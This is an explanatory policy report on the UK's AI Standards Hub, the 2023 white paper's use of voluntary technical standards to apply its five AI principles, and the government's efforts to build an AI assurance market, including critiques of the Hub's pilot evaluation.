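# The UK AI Standards Hub and the UK's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation

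## What the AI Standards Hub is and what its pilot showed

The AI Standards Hub is a British partnership that helps organisations find, use and contribute to technical standards for artificial intelligence. The Alan Turing Institute launched it in October 2022 with government money and two partners, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the British Standards Institution (BSI). The Hub is a small part of a larger policy, which the government set out in a white paper in March 2023. The government asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, to apply five broad principles to AI within their own fields, and chose not to write a new AI law. A bank cannot work out what to measure from the word "fairness" alone, so the government expected technical standards to supply some of the missing detail. For that to happen, British firms and regulators had to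 know that the standards existed and ideally help write them, and the Hub's job was to bring this about.

### Standards, certification and accreditation

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out requirements, methods or good practice. A standard for bicycle helmets, for example, can set the height from which a laboratory drops a helmet, the shape of the anvil it lands on and the greatest shock that may reach a dummy head inside. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. Even a voluntary standard is useful, because it lets the factory and the shop mean the same thing by a "safe" helmet.

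Committees of people from companies, universities, government and consumer groups write these documents by consensus, and outsiders can comment on the drafts. The main international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which issue their AI standards jointly under the label ISO/IEC. The three European bodies are CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications institute ETSI. BSI publishes British standards and represents UK interests in all five bodies, according to *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, the announcement of the Hub by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). A British company that objects to a clause in an ISO/IEC draft will normally take its complaint to a BSI committee.

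When a laboratory drops the helmet on the anvil and reports the result, it is providing assurance. AI assurance likewise means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, for example through an audit, a test or an impact assessment. If an outside body then attests that the helmet meets the standard, that is certification. Buyers may still doubt the certifier's competence, so there is also accreditation, in which the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) checks that the UK's certifiers, testers and inspectors are competent and impartial. All of these activities rely on the standard, which is why DCMS called it "a common basis for verifying AI".

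The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. UKAS describes it as the first international standard meant to help organisations innovate with AI while protecting society from the risks. Unlike a helmet's impact test, a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly evidence of how the organisation is run, and a company can hold one without anyone outside it having tested a particular model.

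### How the Hub came about

The government first announced the Hub in its ten-year National AI Strategy of September 2021, according to techUK's *New hub launched to test AI standards*. On 12 January 2022 DCMS, which then ran AI policy, named the Turing Institute as leader of a pilot, partly to promote good governance and partly to strengthen the UK's national position. The press release mentions boosting investment and employment now that the UK has left the European Union, and the minister, Chris Philp, wanted Britain to "lead the world in developing AI standards". That ambition goes far beyond helping people find documents, which matters for judging the results.

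The partners then held six roundtables with companies and other groups, according to the AI Standards Hub, and launched the Hub on 12 October 2022. Some pages give the wrong year. The Henry Royce Institute's *Launch of AI Standards Hub* (2023) is dated 25 October 2023 and reports a launch "on 12 October", which implies 2023. But Computer Weekly's *Turing launches government-backed AI standards information hub* (2022) had covered the event a year earlier, and the Royce page still lists DCMS as the sponsor, months after the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had taken over AI policy.

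Each founding partner brings something the others lack. The Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, contributes research and led the pilot. BSI knows how standards committees work and has seats on them. NPL, the national institute for measurement science, works on how to measure an AI system's performance and how much confidence to place in the measurement. Standards depend on reliable measurement; a helmet standard, for example, would be worthless if no two laboratories could agree on the size of the shock.

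The AI Standards Hub groups its activities under four "pillars". The first is an online observatory, mainly a searchable database of AI standards that other bodies have published or are drafting. The other three cover discussion forums and workshops, online courses and live training, and published research, such as surveys of where standards are missing. The Hub pays special attention to small firms and civil society organisations, which rarely sit on standards committees.

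BSI's committees write the standards, not the Hub, and visitors who want to comment on a draft must go from the Hub's website to BSI's. The Hub is also not a regulator, so it cannot inspect or fine companies or require them to adopt a standard. It can therefore only have an effect by influencing other people's decisions, such as when a firm reads about a standard and adopts it, or a charity takes a course and then persuades a committee to change a draft.

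### The evaluation of the pilot

The pilot ran for six months, from October 2022 to March 2023, on about £1.3 million of government seed funding plus contributions in kind from the partners. DSIT then commissioned a review from Oxford Information Labs, a consultancy that works on internet governance. *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023) drew mainly on four sources. DSIT surveyed Hub users in February and March 2023 and held 16 structured interviews with them. The consultants sent their own questionnaire to DSIT and the three partners, and read the monitoring reports the partners had submitted during the pilot.

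The department that had created and paid for the Hub also collected most of the evidence from its users. The rest came largely from the organisations running it. This need not have biased the answers, but "independent" describes the analysis better than the data. There was no comparison group. There was also no survey from before the launch, so respondents had to recall how much they had known about standards before they came across the Hub. Most rated that knowledge as limited or partial.

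The pilot's output was respectable for half a year. By the end, the database held 346 standards, and users had searched it more than 6,000 times. The website had 15,100 visitors and 869 user accounts. The partners also produced seven online training modules, two research reports and 16 blog posts. The Turing Institute counted 801 live attendees across 13 events, but the launch alone drew 1,024 people, 916 of them online. Either the 13 events leave out the launch or the two counts use different definitions.

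Before setting up a forum for regulators, the Hub's partners asked them what obstacles they faced. The regulators said they lacked the time to influence standards and did not understand them well enough. Attendance at the forum then grew from 21 people to 71, from 25 regulatory bodies. This participation has some value if the UK is to rely entirely on existing regulators for AI policy.

The headline percentages come from a survey with 29 responses, or 3.3% of account holders, and not everyone answered every question. Most statements asked for a score from 1 to 10. Taylor and colleagues counted scores of 6 to 10 as "promoters", a 5 as "passive" and anything lower as "opponents". This is generous compared with the Net Promoter Score, a market-research measure with similar terms, in which only a 9 or 10 makes a promoter and a 6 counts as a detractor. The table converts the percentages back into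 numbers of respondents.

| What respondents rated | Reported share | People | Share if one person changes side |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hub's resources met their expectations | 61% | 17 of 28 | 57% |
| The Hub helps the UK AI community influence and engage with standards | 68% | 17 of 25 | 64% |
| The Hub helps give the UK a recognised international voice in standards development | 67% | 16 of 24 | 62.5% |
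| A further statement about the UK's international voice | 56% | 14 of 25 | 52% |
| The Hub is a good place to collaborate and share knowledge | 82.4% | 14 of 17 (inferred) | 76% |

The most favourable figure, 82.4%, is reported without the number of answers behind it. It cannot be a share of all 29 respondents, since 23 of 29 is 79.3% and 24 of 29 is 82.8%. With 29 or fewer answers, the only fraction that rounds to 82.4% is 14 of 17. If the figure came from that fraction, 12 respondents skipped the question or were left out of the count, and the 14 who liked the Hub as a place to collaborate were just under half of all respondents.

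With groups this small, one person's answer changes a percentage by between 3.6 and 5.9 points, and sampling error is larger still. Even if the 25 people behind the 68% were a random sample from a large body of users, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 83%, so the survey could not establish that a majority of users agreed. The sample was not random, because people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to fill in a form about it, as Taylor and colleagues point out. They also highlight that every academic respondent thought the Hub was helping the UK community engage with standards, but an academic subgroup of 29 people is small.

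The evaluation prints the same statement about the UK's international voice twice, once with 67% agreement and once with 56%. The questionnaire in its appendix has three similar statements, about the UK's voice in standards development, in market behaviour and in policy decisions, so the 56% probably belongs to one of the last two. Only the 67% figure appears in the executive summary.

### Awareness and adoption

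Nearly all the evidence concerns what people knew about standards and how they felt about the Hub, but the policy depends on organisations using standards and British participants shaping them. This is a harder problem than the small samples, which a bigger survey could fix.

The evidence on awareness is decent and does not depend on the percentages. People searched the database thousands of times. Interviewees, who found the standards world "impenetrable" and "excessively political", described specific ways the Hub helped, such as letting them filter standards by topic and see what stage a draft had reached. Several said it filled a gap they had not been aware of.

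There is much less evidence that the Hub influenced the standards themselves. The Hub recommended that users comment on four draft standards, and users clicked through to BSI's drafts 793 times. One civil society interviewee thought that training let people contribute more than a vote. Workshops with certification bodies also brought participants into the drafting process earlier than usual. These are plausible first steps, but the evaluation doesn't report how many comments users submitted, how many people joined a committee, or how many clauses changed as a result. There is even less evidence about the Hub's effect on adoption, which most interviewees said they had no way to judge because the Hub was so new.

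Six months was too short to show the pilot's effects, because a standard can take years to draft, and ISO/IEC 42001 had not yet come out when the pilot ended. There is also no agreed way to measure such effects. More than three years after the Hub's launch, NIST (2026), the American standards and measurement agency, was still setting out only "a possible approach" to evaluating the development of AI standards. But the partners could have tracked some simple measures. They told the consultants they wanted figures such as the percentage increase in UK participation in standards development.

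Taylor and colleagues also claim "strong evidence" of impact on domestic policy. They mainly cite mentions of the Hub in the white paper and other government strategies, and DSIT's report of growing interest in it across government. This assessment seems too generous. DSIT had funded the Hub and was responsible for the white paper, so the mention there shows that the department supported its own project. Users could see little of any influence on government, and some interviewees pointed out that other initiatives were working on the same policy at the time.

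The executive summary calls the pilot "widely successful", and the conclusion calls it "extremely successful". But the document also advises caution about its survey percentages, warns that disengaged users may be missing, and notes that its account of how the partnership worked relies mostly on the partners' own reports. It found limited involvement by civil society, more interest around London than elsewhere, and difficulty in turning discussion into joint projects. The evidence shows that the partners built what they had promised and that the people who used it were mostly pleased, but it does not support a much broader claim of success.

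Later accounts repeated the verdict more readily than the cautions. In October 2023, DSIT's *AI Standards Hub*, a summary on the government's website, described the Hub's "great impact" and repeated the figures of nearly 70%, 82.4% and 67% without mentioning that 29 people had answered the survey. In the press, EM360Tech reported that 67% considered the Hub the top coalition in the UK for promoting international discussion of AI standards. The survey had no question about this. The phrase about a leading coalition came from the interviews, and someone had attached a survey percentage to it.

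### The Hub since 2023

Funding was the evaluators' most urgent concern. The partners told them that a six-month horizon had made it hard to set long-term goals. DSIT wanted the partners to take full ownership and find other funders, but the partners wanted DSIT to keep contributing. Taylor and colleagues advised them to spend the next six months on a plan for two to three years, and suggested that DSIT might join as a formal partner. Neither the Hub's description of itself nor the later contract papers give a sum for the years after the pilot, so the financial outcome is hard to trace. The Hub survived and still names DSIT as its government supporter.

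After the evaluation, the Turing Institute's chief executive, Jean Innes, spoke of "expanding internationally in the next phase" (Electronic Specifier, *Independent report finds UK leads the way with AI Standards Hub*). The institute presented the Hub as an international project at the AI Action Summit in 2025. The Paris Peace Forum's *AI Standards Hub* (2025) lists closer collaboration between the global north and south among the project's aims. The first AI Standards Hub Global Summit took place the same year.

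The second took place in Glasgow and online on 16 and 17 March 2026. The AI Standards Hub organised it with the OECD, the UN human rights office and three other organisations. The speakers included officials from ISO, IEC and ETSI and the chair of the European committee that is drafting standards to support the EU's AI Act. In-person attendance was by invitation, and the public could watch a livestream. DSIT held its own *UK Digital Standards Summit* in the same city straight afterwards. The Hub's events page lists that summit as the AI Standards Hub's, which suggests that the department still found the association useful.

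Such a gathering is good evidence that the Hub can bring people together. In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, Pratt describes a workshop that his organisation, Partnership on AI, ran there with NPL, which had recently announced a Centre for AI Measurement. Of those attending, 52% named low demand for assurance as one of the biggest gaps in the field. Pratt also reports that companies were already adopting AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, while ISO's work on guidance for them was still at an early planning stage.

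The Hub's partnership has changed. The summit programme lists UKAS among the Hub's "partner organisations", and a UKAS manager joined the three founders in welcoming delegates. The Hub's website includes UKAS among the organisations behind the Hub but still describes the partnership as having three members. The addition makes sense because UKAS now accredits bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI was the first it accredited. Florian Ostmann, who had led the work on the Hub at the Turing Institute, has moved to the London School of Economics and spoke in Glasgow in his new capacity.

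DSIT has paid for a second evaluation. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site, records an award of £49,860 to the consultancy Europe Economics for work from August 2025 to February 2026. The order form, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form and Order Schedules)*, gives the review period as April 2023 to March 2025 and lists methods including interviews, case studies and an impact evaluation. Two years should allow a better test than six months did. The results do not appear to be public. A DSIT survey invitation that seems to belong to this evaluation covers engagement, awareness, training and collaboration, much as in 2023, and its introduction does not mention whether anyone has adopted a standard.

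## How the 2023 white paper used standards to apply its principles

Five months after the Hub's launch, ministers explained how Britain would regulate AI without an AI law. The white paper, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), rests on five principles:

- **Safety, security and robustness:** an AI system should work reliably and resist attack throughout its life, and the people behind it should keep assessing the risks.
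- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI and, where it matters, how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Fairness:** a system should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance:** it should be clear who answers for the system.
- **Contestability and redress:** people should be able to challenge a decision that harms them.

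The government left existing regulators to apply the principles because the risk of AI depends on how it is used. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop needs less supervision than a similar one that helps to diagnose patients. Ministers thought regulators who already knew each field would judge these differences better than a new AI regulator would.

The principles had no statutory force because ministers worried that rigid rules would hold back innovation and make it harder to respond as the technology changed. They expected to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles later, when parliamentary time allowed, unless the voluntary version worked. Under that duty, a regulator would have had to show that it had considered the principles, but it could still have decided that its sector needed no action. Regulators also gained no new powers.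 In a footnote, the government warned that a regulator that enforced a principle beyond its existing remit could face a legal challenge.

Central government kept a supporting role, with a team that would track risks across the economy, look for gaps and contradictions between regulators, and check whether the framework was working.

### The gap between a principle and an instruction

One of the government's examples is a lender that uses an AI model to score loan applicants. At least three regulators have an interest in the model: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises lenders, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). Even if all three agreed that the model should be fair, the lender's data team wouldn't know which measure of fairness to calculate or how large a difference between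 groups should stop the launch.

The government expected guidance from regulators to close part of this gap, and in Part 4 of the white paper it proposed using technical standards and assurance techniques to close more of it. Standards have some advantages over legislation. A committee can revise a standard without waiting for Parliament, and several regulators can refer to the same one. A firm that follows an international standard may also find it easier to sell abroad.

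### The three layers

Box 4.1 of the white paper sets out a "layered approach", in which regulators identify relevant standards and encourage firms to adopt them, starting with the most general standards.

The first layer consists of standards, mostly on management, risk and quality, that any organisation can apply to any kind of AI. If all regulators encourage the same standards, a lender that answers to three regulators can build a single set of procedures. The government's examples include ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI work, and ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risks.

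The second layer deals with specific problems that arise in many sectors, such as bias or a lack of transparency. Examples include ISO/IEC TR 24027, which covers bias, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' IEEE 7001, which defines testable levels of transparency. The government suggested that regulators could add guidance for their own sectors at this layer.

The third layer consists of standards for a single sector, which help firms meet specific legal requirements. In the government's example, the medicines regulator, the MHRA, might cite the British standard BS 30440 in its guidance on AI medical devices, for use alongside the more general standards.

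An annex matches the principles to named standards. The table gives a selection.

| Principle | Standard named in 2023 | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety-related systems | 2024 |
| Transparency and explainability | IEEE 7001 | Levels of transparency | 2021 |
| Transparency and explainability | ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Methods of explaining AI systems | 2025 |
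| Transparency and explainability | ISO/IEC 12792 | What to disclose about a system | 2025 |
| Fairness | ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Measuring and reducing bias | 2021 |
| Fairness | ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Treating unwanted bias | 2024 |
| Accountability and governance | ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management | 2023 |
| Accountability and governance | ISO/IEC 42001 | Management systems | 2023 |
| Contestability and redress | None | | |

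Much of this list was still in draft when the white paper came out. ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, according to *Part 1*, an overview of UK AI regulation by the law firm RPC. The two ISO/IEC documents on transparency were still under development in February 2024, when the government issued its first guidance to regulators, *Implementing the UK’s AI regulatory principles*. For more than two years, then, a regulator that wanted to recommend a finished transparency standard had few options besides IEEE 7001.

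The empty last row is a bigger problem, because even in 2024 the government offered no standard for contestability, the principle a rejected loan applicant might well care about most.

### A lender with unequal approval rates

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the lender's model approves 60% of applicants from group A and 45% of applicants from group B.

At the first layer, the lender would use ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 to put someone in charge of the model, record unfair rejection as a risk and decide how often to review it. These procedures make it more likely that somebody notices the 15-point gap in approval rates, but they don't determine whether the gap is acceptable. A well-run lender could follow both standards and still approve the two groups at 60% and 45%.

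The government placed its credit-scoring example at the second layer. It suggested that the FCA (for lending) and the EHRC (for recruitment) could promote standards on bias to the providers of scoring models. ISO/IEC TR 24027 describes techniques for measuring bias and possible ways to reduce it. The simplest measure compares approval rates, which differ here by 15 percentage points. Another common measure compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay the loan.

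| Illustrative figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 600 (60%) | 450 (45%) |
| Would repay | 640 | 480 |
| Would repay and approved | 560 (87.5% of those who would repay) | 420 (87.5% of those who would repay) |

The model favours group A by the first measure but treats creditworthy applicants from both groups equally by the second. Both calculations are correct, so the lender has to choose which kind of equality matters. It may also lack the data it needs. A lender cannot observe whether the people it turned down would have repaid, and to compare groups it must know which group each applicant belongs to. The government acknowledged in the white paper that a fairness check may require such sensitive personal data.

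ISO/IEC TR 24027 is a technical report (TR), a type of ISO/IEC document that provides information and isn't allowed to contain requirements. It can help the lender calculate the 15 points, but it can't set a limit that would require the lender to reduce them.

The lender therefore has to make the first decision itself. Regulators then give their view, since the government asked them to "interpret and articulate" what fairness means in their sectors. If a rejected applicant sues, a court makes the final decision. Under the Equality Act 2010, a practice that puts people of a particular race or sex at a disadvantage is generally unlawful unless the lender can show it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, and this test does not set a percentage.

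A third-layer standard for lending could in principle supply one, but the government didn't name any. It did mention the sector-specific fairness requirements in the FCA's Handbook, but those are a regulator's rules, not a technical standard, so the standards in the government's example don't answer the hardest question.

### Encouragement in the UK, presumption in the EU

In Box 4.1, the government wrote that several regulators "should" encourage firms to adopt the first-layer standards, and that regulators "could" do the same for the other two layers. It did not ask them to make any standard compulsory. In its 2024 guidance, it asked regulators to map and cite the relevant standards, but added that this did not mean prescribing them. A British lender has no legal duty to follow ISO/IEC TR 24027. Following it may give the lender useful evidence of good practice, but no formal legal protection.

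The EU gives some standards much more legal weight. Its AI Act of 2024 classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and their providers must meet legal requirements on matters such as data quality, risk management and human oversight. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write "harmonised" standards that turn these requirements into technical detail. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the requirements it covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. Providers can comply in another way, but they must then show that their system meets the requirements, so they have a strong reason to use the standard even though it is voluntary.

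The presumption applies only to the AI Act and would not decide a discrimination claim. It also depends on finished standards, and the European committee was still drafting them in March 2026, when its chair spoke at the Hub's summit.

British regulators can also use standards this way in some fields. The UK government noted in the white paper that the MHRA regularly designates standards that give manufacturers a presumption of conformity, while other regulators' thinking about standards was "nascent". The same approach would not have worked for AI in general, because a presumption of conformity only makes sense if there is a legal requirement to conform to, and the five principles were not legal requirements.

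### Objections to relying on voluntary standards

The government received 409 written responses to its consultation on the white paper. It summarised and answered them in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (February 2024). Support for standards was strong, and many respondents praised the Hub, but some doubted that anyone could enforce the principles without a statute. Most favoured the proposed duty on regulators, and around a third wanted further targeted legislation. The government replied that a voluntary approach offered "critical adaptability" for now and that it would keep the question under review.

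The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells, in *Initial guidance on pro-innovation AI regulation*, pointed out that the government's position had weakened. In 2023 ministers clearly expected regulators to apply the principles, with a legal duty to follow if they didn't. Under the 2024 guidance, the principles were voluntary and each regulator had discretion over their use. Sanchez-Graells argued that campaigners would find it hard to press for the duty when the government had set no date for judging the voluntary approach. This seems right, because the prospect of legislation could only motivate regulators if they expected someone to check on them, and in early 2024 the government was still planning a consultation on how to do that.

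Regulators also differed in their ability to use standards. The government had admitted in the white paper that many lacked technical expertise, largely because they struggled to recruit. Chris Thomas, a researcher at the Turing Institute, wrote in *AI Standards Hub research update* that regulators' awareness of standards was still low, and that there was too little work on how standards related to the principles. Most consultation respondents wanted a shared pool of AI experts. The government preferred a £10 million fund, because regulators had asked for tools and skills specific to their fields. Divided equally among 13 regulators, the fund would give each about £770,000.

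The Hub responded with research in which Thomas and colleagues began to sort standards by whether each was directly relevant to a principle, whether it helped or hindered it, how much of the principle it covered, and whether it contained requirements or only recommendations. This was probably the Hub's closest match to what the white paper needed, since a regulator could have used the results to choose which standards to cite. However, the research was still "ongoing" when the Hub held an event about it on 27 March 2024, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Operationalising the UK’s AI regulation principles* (2024). That was a year after the white paper and about five weeks before regulators had to publish their own plans for AI.

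A deeper objection is that power over value judgements would pass from public bodies to standards committees. Sanchez-Graells expected regulators with few experts to treat industry-led standards as the default, and called this "regulatory tunnelling". He thought central government should have vetted the standards once for all regulators, so that they did not duplicate the work or reach conflicting conclusions. The government had written in its guidance that it was not endorsing any standard and that each regulator should judge what was suitable. That doesn't answer his complaint that each regulator would have to do this alone.

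The lending example suggests a slightly different worry, which is that if the FCA only cited ISO/IEC TR 24027, lenders would make most of the value judgement themselves, and they have a commercial interest in the answer. A committee can influence which measures of bias lenders know about, but the report doesn't impose the committee's view of an acceptable gap.

Sanchez-Graells also noticed that the guidance was most developed for principles that already had standards. The principle of contestability and redress got the least attention, perhaps because no standard addressed it. Yet most consultation respondents thought that existing routes to redress were inadequate, as litigation is expensive and people may not realise that AI has harmed them. The government replied that regulators were already using their existing powers to apply this principle, and that it was still working on legal liability.

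The last objection is that committees hear mostly from those who can afford to take part. The Hub largely accepts this. *The UK’s National AI Strategy*, by the AI Standards Hub, says that small firms and civil society organisations find the standards landscape especially difficult to navigate, and offers training, practical tools and a place to meet to help them. The evaluation of the pilot nevertheless found that civil society involvement was limited. Training helps a charity understand a draft, but the charity still has to pay someone to follow a committee's work for several years.

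### What regulators and ministers did next

In its February 2024 response, the government reaffirmed the three layers and postponed the legal duty. It also asked 13 regulators, and an office within the business department, to publish their strategic approaches to AI by 30 April. All 13 regulators, including the FCA, the ICO, the EHRC and the MHRA, did so, according to the UK government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024).

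This exercise was a poor test of whether regulators were using standards, because the government asked about risks, guidance, skills, cooperation and plans for the coming year, but not about standards or the Hub. When the government published the plans together, its list of the help regulators were getting did not mention standards or the Hub either. The list covered the £10 million, the new guidance, a proposed steering committee and an advisory service for innovators.

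The plans revealed large differences between regulators. Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence UK regulatory outlook May 2024* (2024) describes "wide variation" in how much they engaged with AI. A later survey by another law firm, Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*, also found differences. The competition regulator had been particularly active. The ICO and the FCA, which both regulate the lender, had issued guidance and discussed good practice but avoided enforcement, as had the communications regulator Ofcom. Some other regulators lacked the money and expertise to do much.

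The government had planned a second, more detailed round of guidance for the summer of 2024, but the Conservatives lost the general election that July. The Labour government kept existing regulators in charge of most uses of AI and promised legislation only for the developers of the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 it had not introduced a general AI bill or the duty on regulators to have due regard to the five principles.

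The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make significant decisions about people without human involvement in more circumstances than before, but they must tell people about such decisions, let them contest the outcome and provide human intervention on request. A rejected loan applicant can rely on these rights whether or not the lender has adopted any standard.

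## How the government tried to build a market for AI assurance

Technical standards for AI protect people only if somebody checks whether organisations follow them. The UK has no AI inspectorate, so since 2021 the government has encouraged private firms to sell this checking as a service. Ministers hoped this market would make AI more trustworthy, persuade more businesses to use AI and become a successful British industry.

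### Why auditors need the same criteria

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a tool that examines photographs of moles and flags suspected skin cancer. Two auditors test it on the same 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer. The tool flags 80 of the cancers, along with 45 of the 900 harmless moles. (These figures are illustrative.)

One auditor passes any tool that classifies at least 90% of patients correctly. This tool passes because it correctly classifies 80 cancers and 855 harmless moles, or 93.5% of patients. The other auditor requires a tool to catch at least 85% of cancers, and this one fails because it catches 80%. Both auditors calculated correctly, but the accuracy test is a poor one for the purpose because a tool that never flagged anybody would be right 90% of the time and would also pass.

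If the seller tells the hospital only that its tool passed an independent audit, the hospital learns very little. A standard could specify the measure, the minimum score and the kinds of patients to include. Two competent auditors should then usually reach the same verdict, and the hospital could compare rival tools.

### From CDEI to the 2025 roadmap

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory unit, started the policy in December 2021 with *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*. CDEI argued that people who rely on an AI system need evidence of whether it is trustworthy, in a form they can understand and compare. It proposed a market of independent assurers, modelled partly on financial audit, with common standards and an accountable profession. The roadmap already contained much of what the government announced four years later.

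In June 2023 CDEI added a portfolio of assurance techniques, prepared with techUK, the technology industry's trade body. Its case studies showed what firms were doing and how this related to the white paper's five principles. The government did not endorse the techniques, so a buyer could learn what a bias audit looked like but not whether a particular audit had been done well.

CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA), part of DSIT, in February 2024. *Introduction to AI assurance*, a beginner's guide to the main techniques and the standards that support them, came out the same month. In November 2024 DSIT consulted on a draft of AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment questionnaire aimed mainly at small firms. It drew on ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and a risk framework from NIST. A firm could use it to find gaps in its procedures, but no one outside the firm would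 check its answers.

DSIT then turned to third-party checks in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which does not mention RTA or the questionnaire. By then, DSIT was publishing assurance policy under its own name.

The Hub helped people find and influence the criteria that assurance services test against, while CDEI and RTA promoted the services themselves. The clearest links between the two efforts are through the Hub's partners. The Turing Institute researched auditors' skills for the 2025 roadmap. Stacie Hoffmann, who oversaw the Hub at DSIT, now heads a new measurement centre at NPL, according to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*.

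### The size of the market

In the roadmap's foreword, the minister, Feryal Clark, counted more than 524 companies in the UK market. Together they employed about 12,500 people, and in 2024 they produced about £1.01 billion of gross value added (the value of their output minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it). The main text gives an estimate of 161 "UK-based" assurance firms, so the larger figure presumably includes many overseas companies that operate in Britain. Clark also noted that third-party assurance firms were a relatively small part of the market, so the £1.01 billion covers more than independent auditing.

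The foreword projects that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), a statement to Parliament, says the market could reach this size if the UK overcame "present barriers to widespread adoption", meaning adoption of AI across the economy. The roadmap mostly deals with barriers inside the assurance market, so the government could carry out every action in it and still not meet the condition.

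Others have been less careful with the numbers. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, a 2026 announcement by the chartered institute for IT, repeats the £18.8 billion forecast, which is nearly 19 times the 2024 figure. In the same announcement, Sue Daley of techUK says the market could grow "six-fold" if "market barriers" are addressed. That would be close to the £6.5 billion DSIT projected in November 2024. These forecasts differ by a factor of three, so they are a weak basis for judging the policy.

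### The four barriers

The government identified four obstacles to a trustworthy market. The most basic was that buyers could not easily judge the quality of assurance. Some certificates of competence existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. The government also cited research by the World Privacy Forum suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

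Skills were scarce because an auditor may need to understand machine learning, law, governance and a particular industry. The Turing Institute found that firms mostly trained auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive and of limited practical use.

Auditors also struggled to get information. A thorough audit may require access to the training data and the model's inner workings, while a lighter one may need only documents. Clients worried about trade secrets and often did not know how much they could safely share. The government suggested that secure computing environments, guidelines and transparency standards could help. It gave IEEE 7001 as an example of such a standard and wrote that it requires all government-funded AI systems to be suitably transparent. This is wrong because the standard is voluntary and its publisher has no authority over governments.

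The last barrier was the difficulty of innovating. Testing methods have to keep up with fast-changing AI systems, but assurance firms had little insight into how developers built those systems, and investors had weak incentives to fund new methods.

### Why the government started with people

The government considered three ways to raise quality.

| Option | What receives the mark of quality | Expected benefit | Main difficulty |
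|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | An individual practitioner | Firms can show that their staff are competent | Nobody has agreed which skills the job requires |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different firms audit in a more consistent way | Certification is slow and costly, and standards are immature |
| Accreditation | An assurance firm | Buyers can find firms that UKAS has checked | There are few standards for UKAS to use |

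The government chose professionalisation because it thought the market was not ready for the alternatives. It warned that certifying a process too early "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". A certificate could also discourage a firm from improving its method as better ones appeared. In cybersecurity, certification under the Common Criteria scheme had taken six months to a year on average, and many firms had decided it was too expensive.

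One of the roadmap's examples shows how immature the standards were. BSI sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets, and uses ISO/IEC TR 24027 to measure bias consistently. The government suggested that certification against this document could follow. But the document is a technical report and contains no requirements for an auditor to check, so a standards committee would have to write some first.

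Starting with people was a sensible response to this, though it doesn't remove the need for criteria. Even if the two auditors of the skin cancer tool were both well trained, honest and on a professional register, they would still disagree. In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Esther Mallowah, the accountants' body's head of technology policy, said auditors could already apply ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work, but that it might not be sufficient. ISAE 3000 governs how an auditor gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. It requires suitable criteria but, like training and registration, does not specify how many cancers a tool should catch.

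The government was not entirely consistent about accreditation. It thought professionalisation had the greatest potential "in the near term", but elsewhere in the roadmap it suggested that accredited certification of management systems might be the most feasible way to improve assurance firms over the same period.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

Accredited certification of AI management was already being trialled. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate first defines which of its activities the certificate will cover. The certifier then reads the company's policies and records and interviews staff to check that the policies are followed. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* describes the standard as covering leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement. Certifiers return at least once a year,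 and a certificate normally lasts three years.

If the maker of the skin cancer tool applied, the certifier would check that it had considered the harm from missed cancers, set a target, tested the tool and acted on the results. If the maker's target were to catch 75% of cancers, the tool would meet it by catching 80%, although it misses one cancer in five. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum score for detecting cancer or for treating groups of patients equally, and it doesn't require the certifier to run the model.

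Publicity for the standard sometimes overstates what it can do. When UKAS accredited BSI, it described the standard as a framework for "ensuring that systems are safe", which is more than a management system can guarantee. The government left the certification of AI products out of the 2025 roadmap, but some certifiers are moving towards it on their own. In October 2026, BSI launched schemes covering high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

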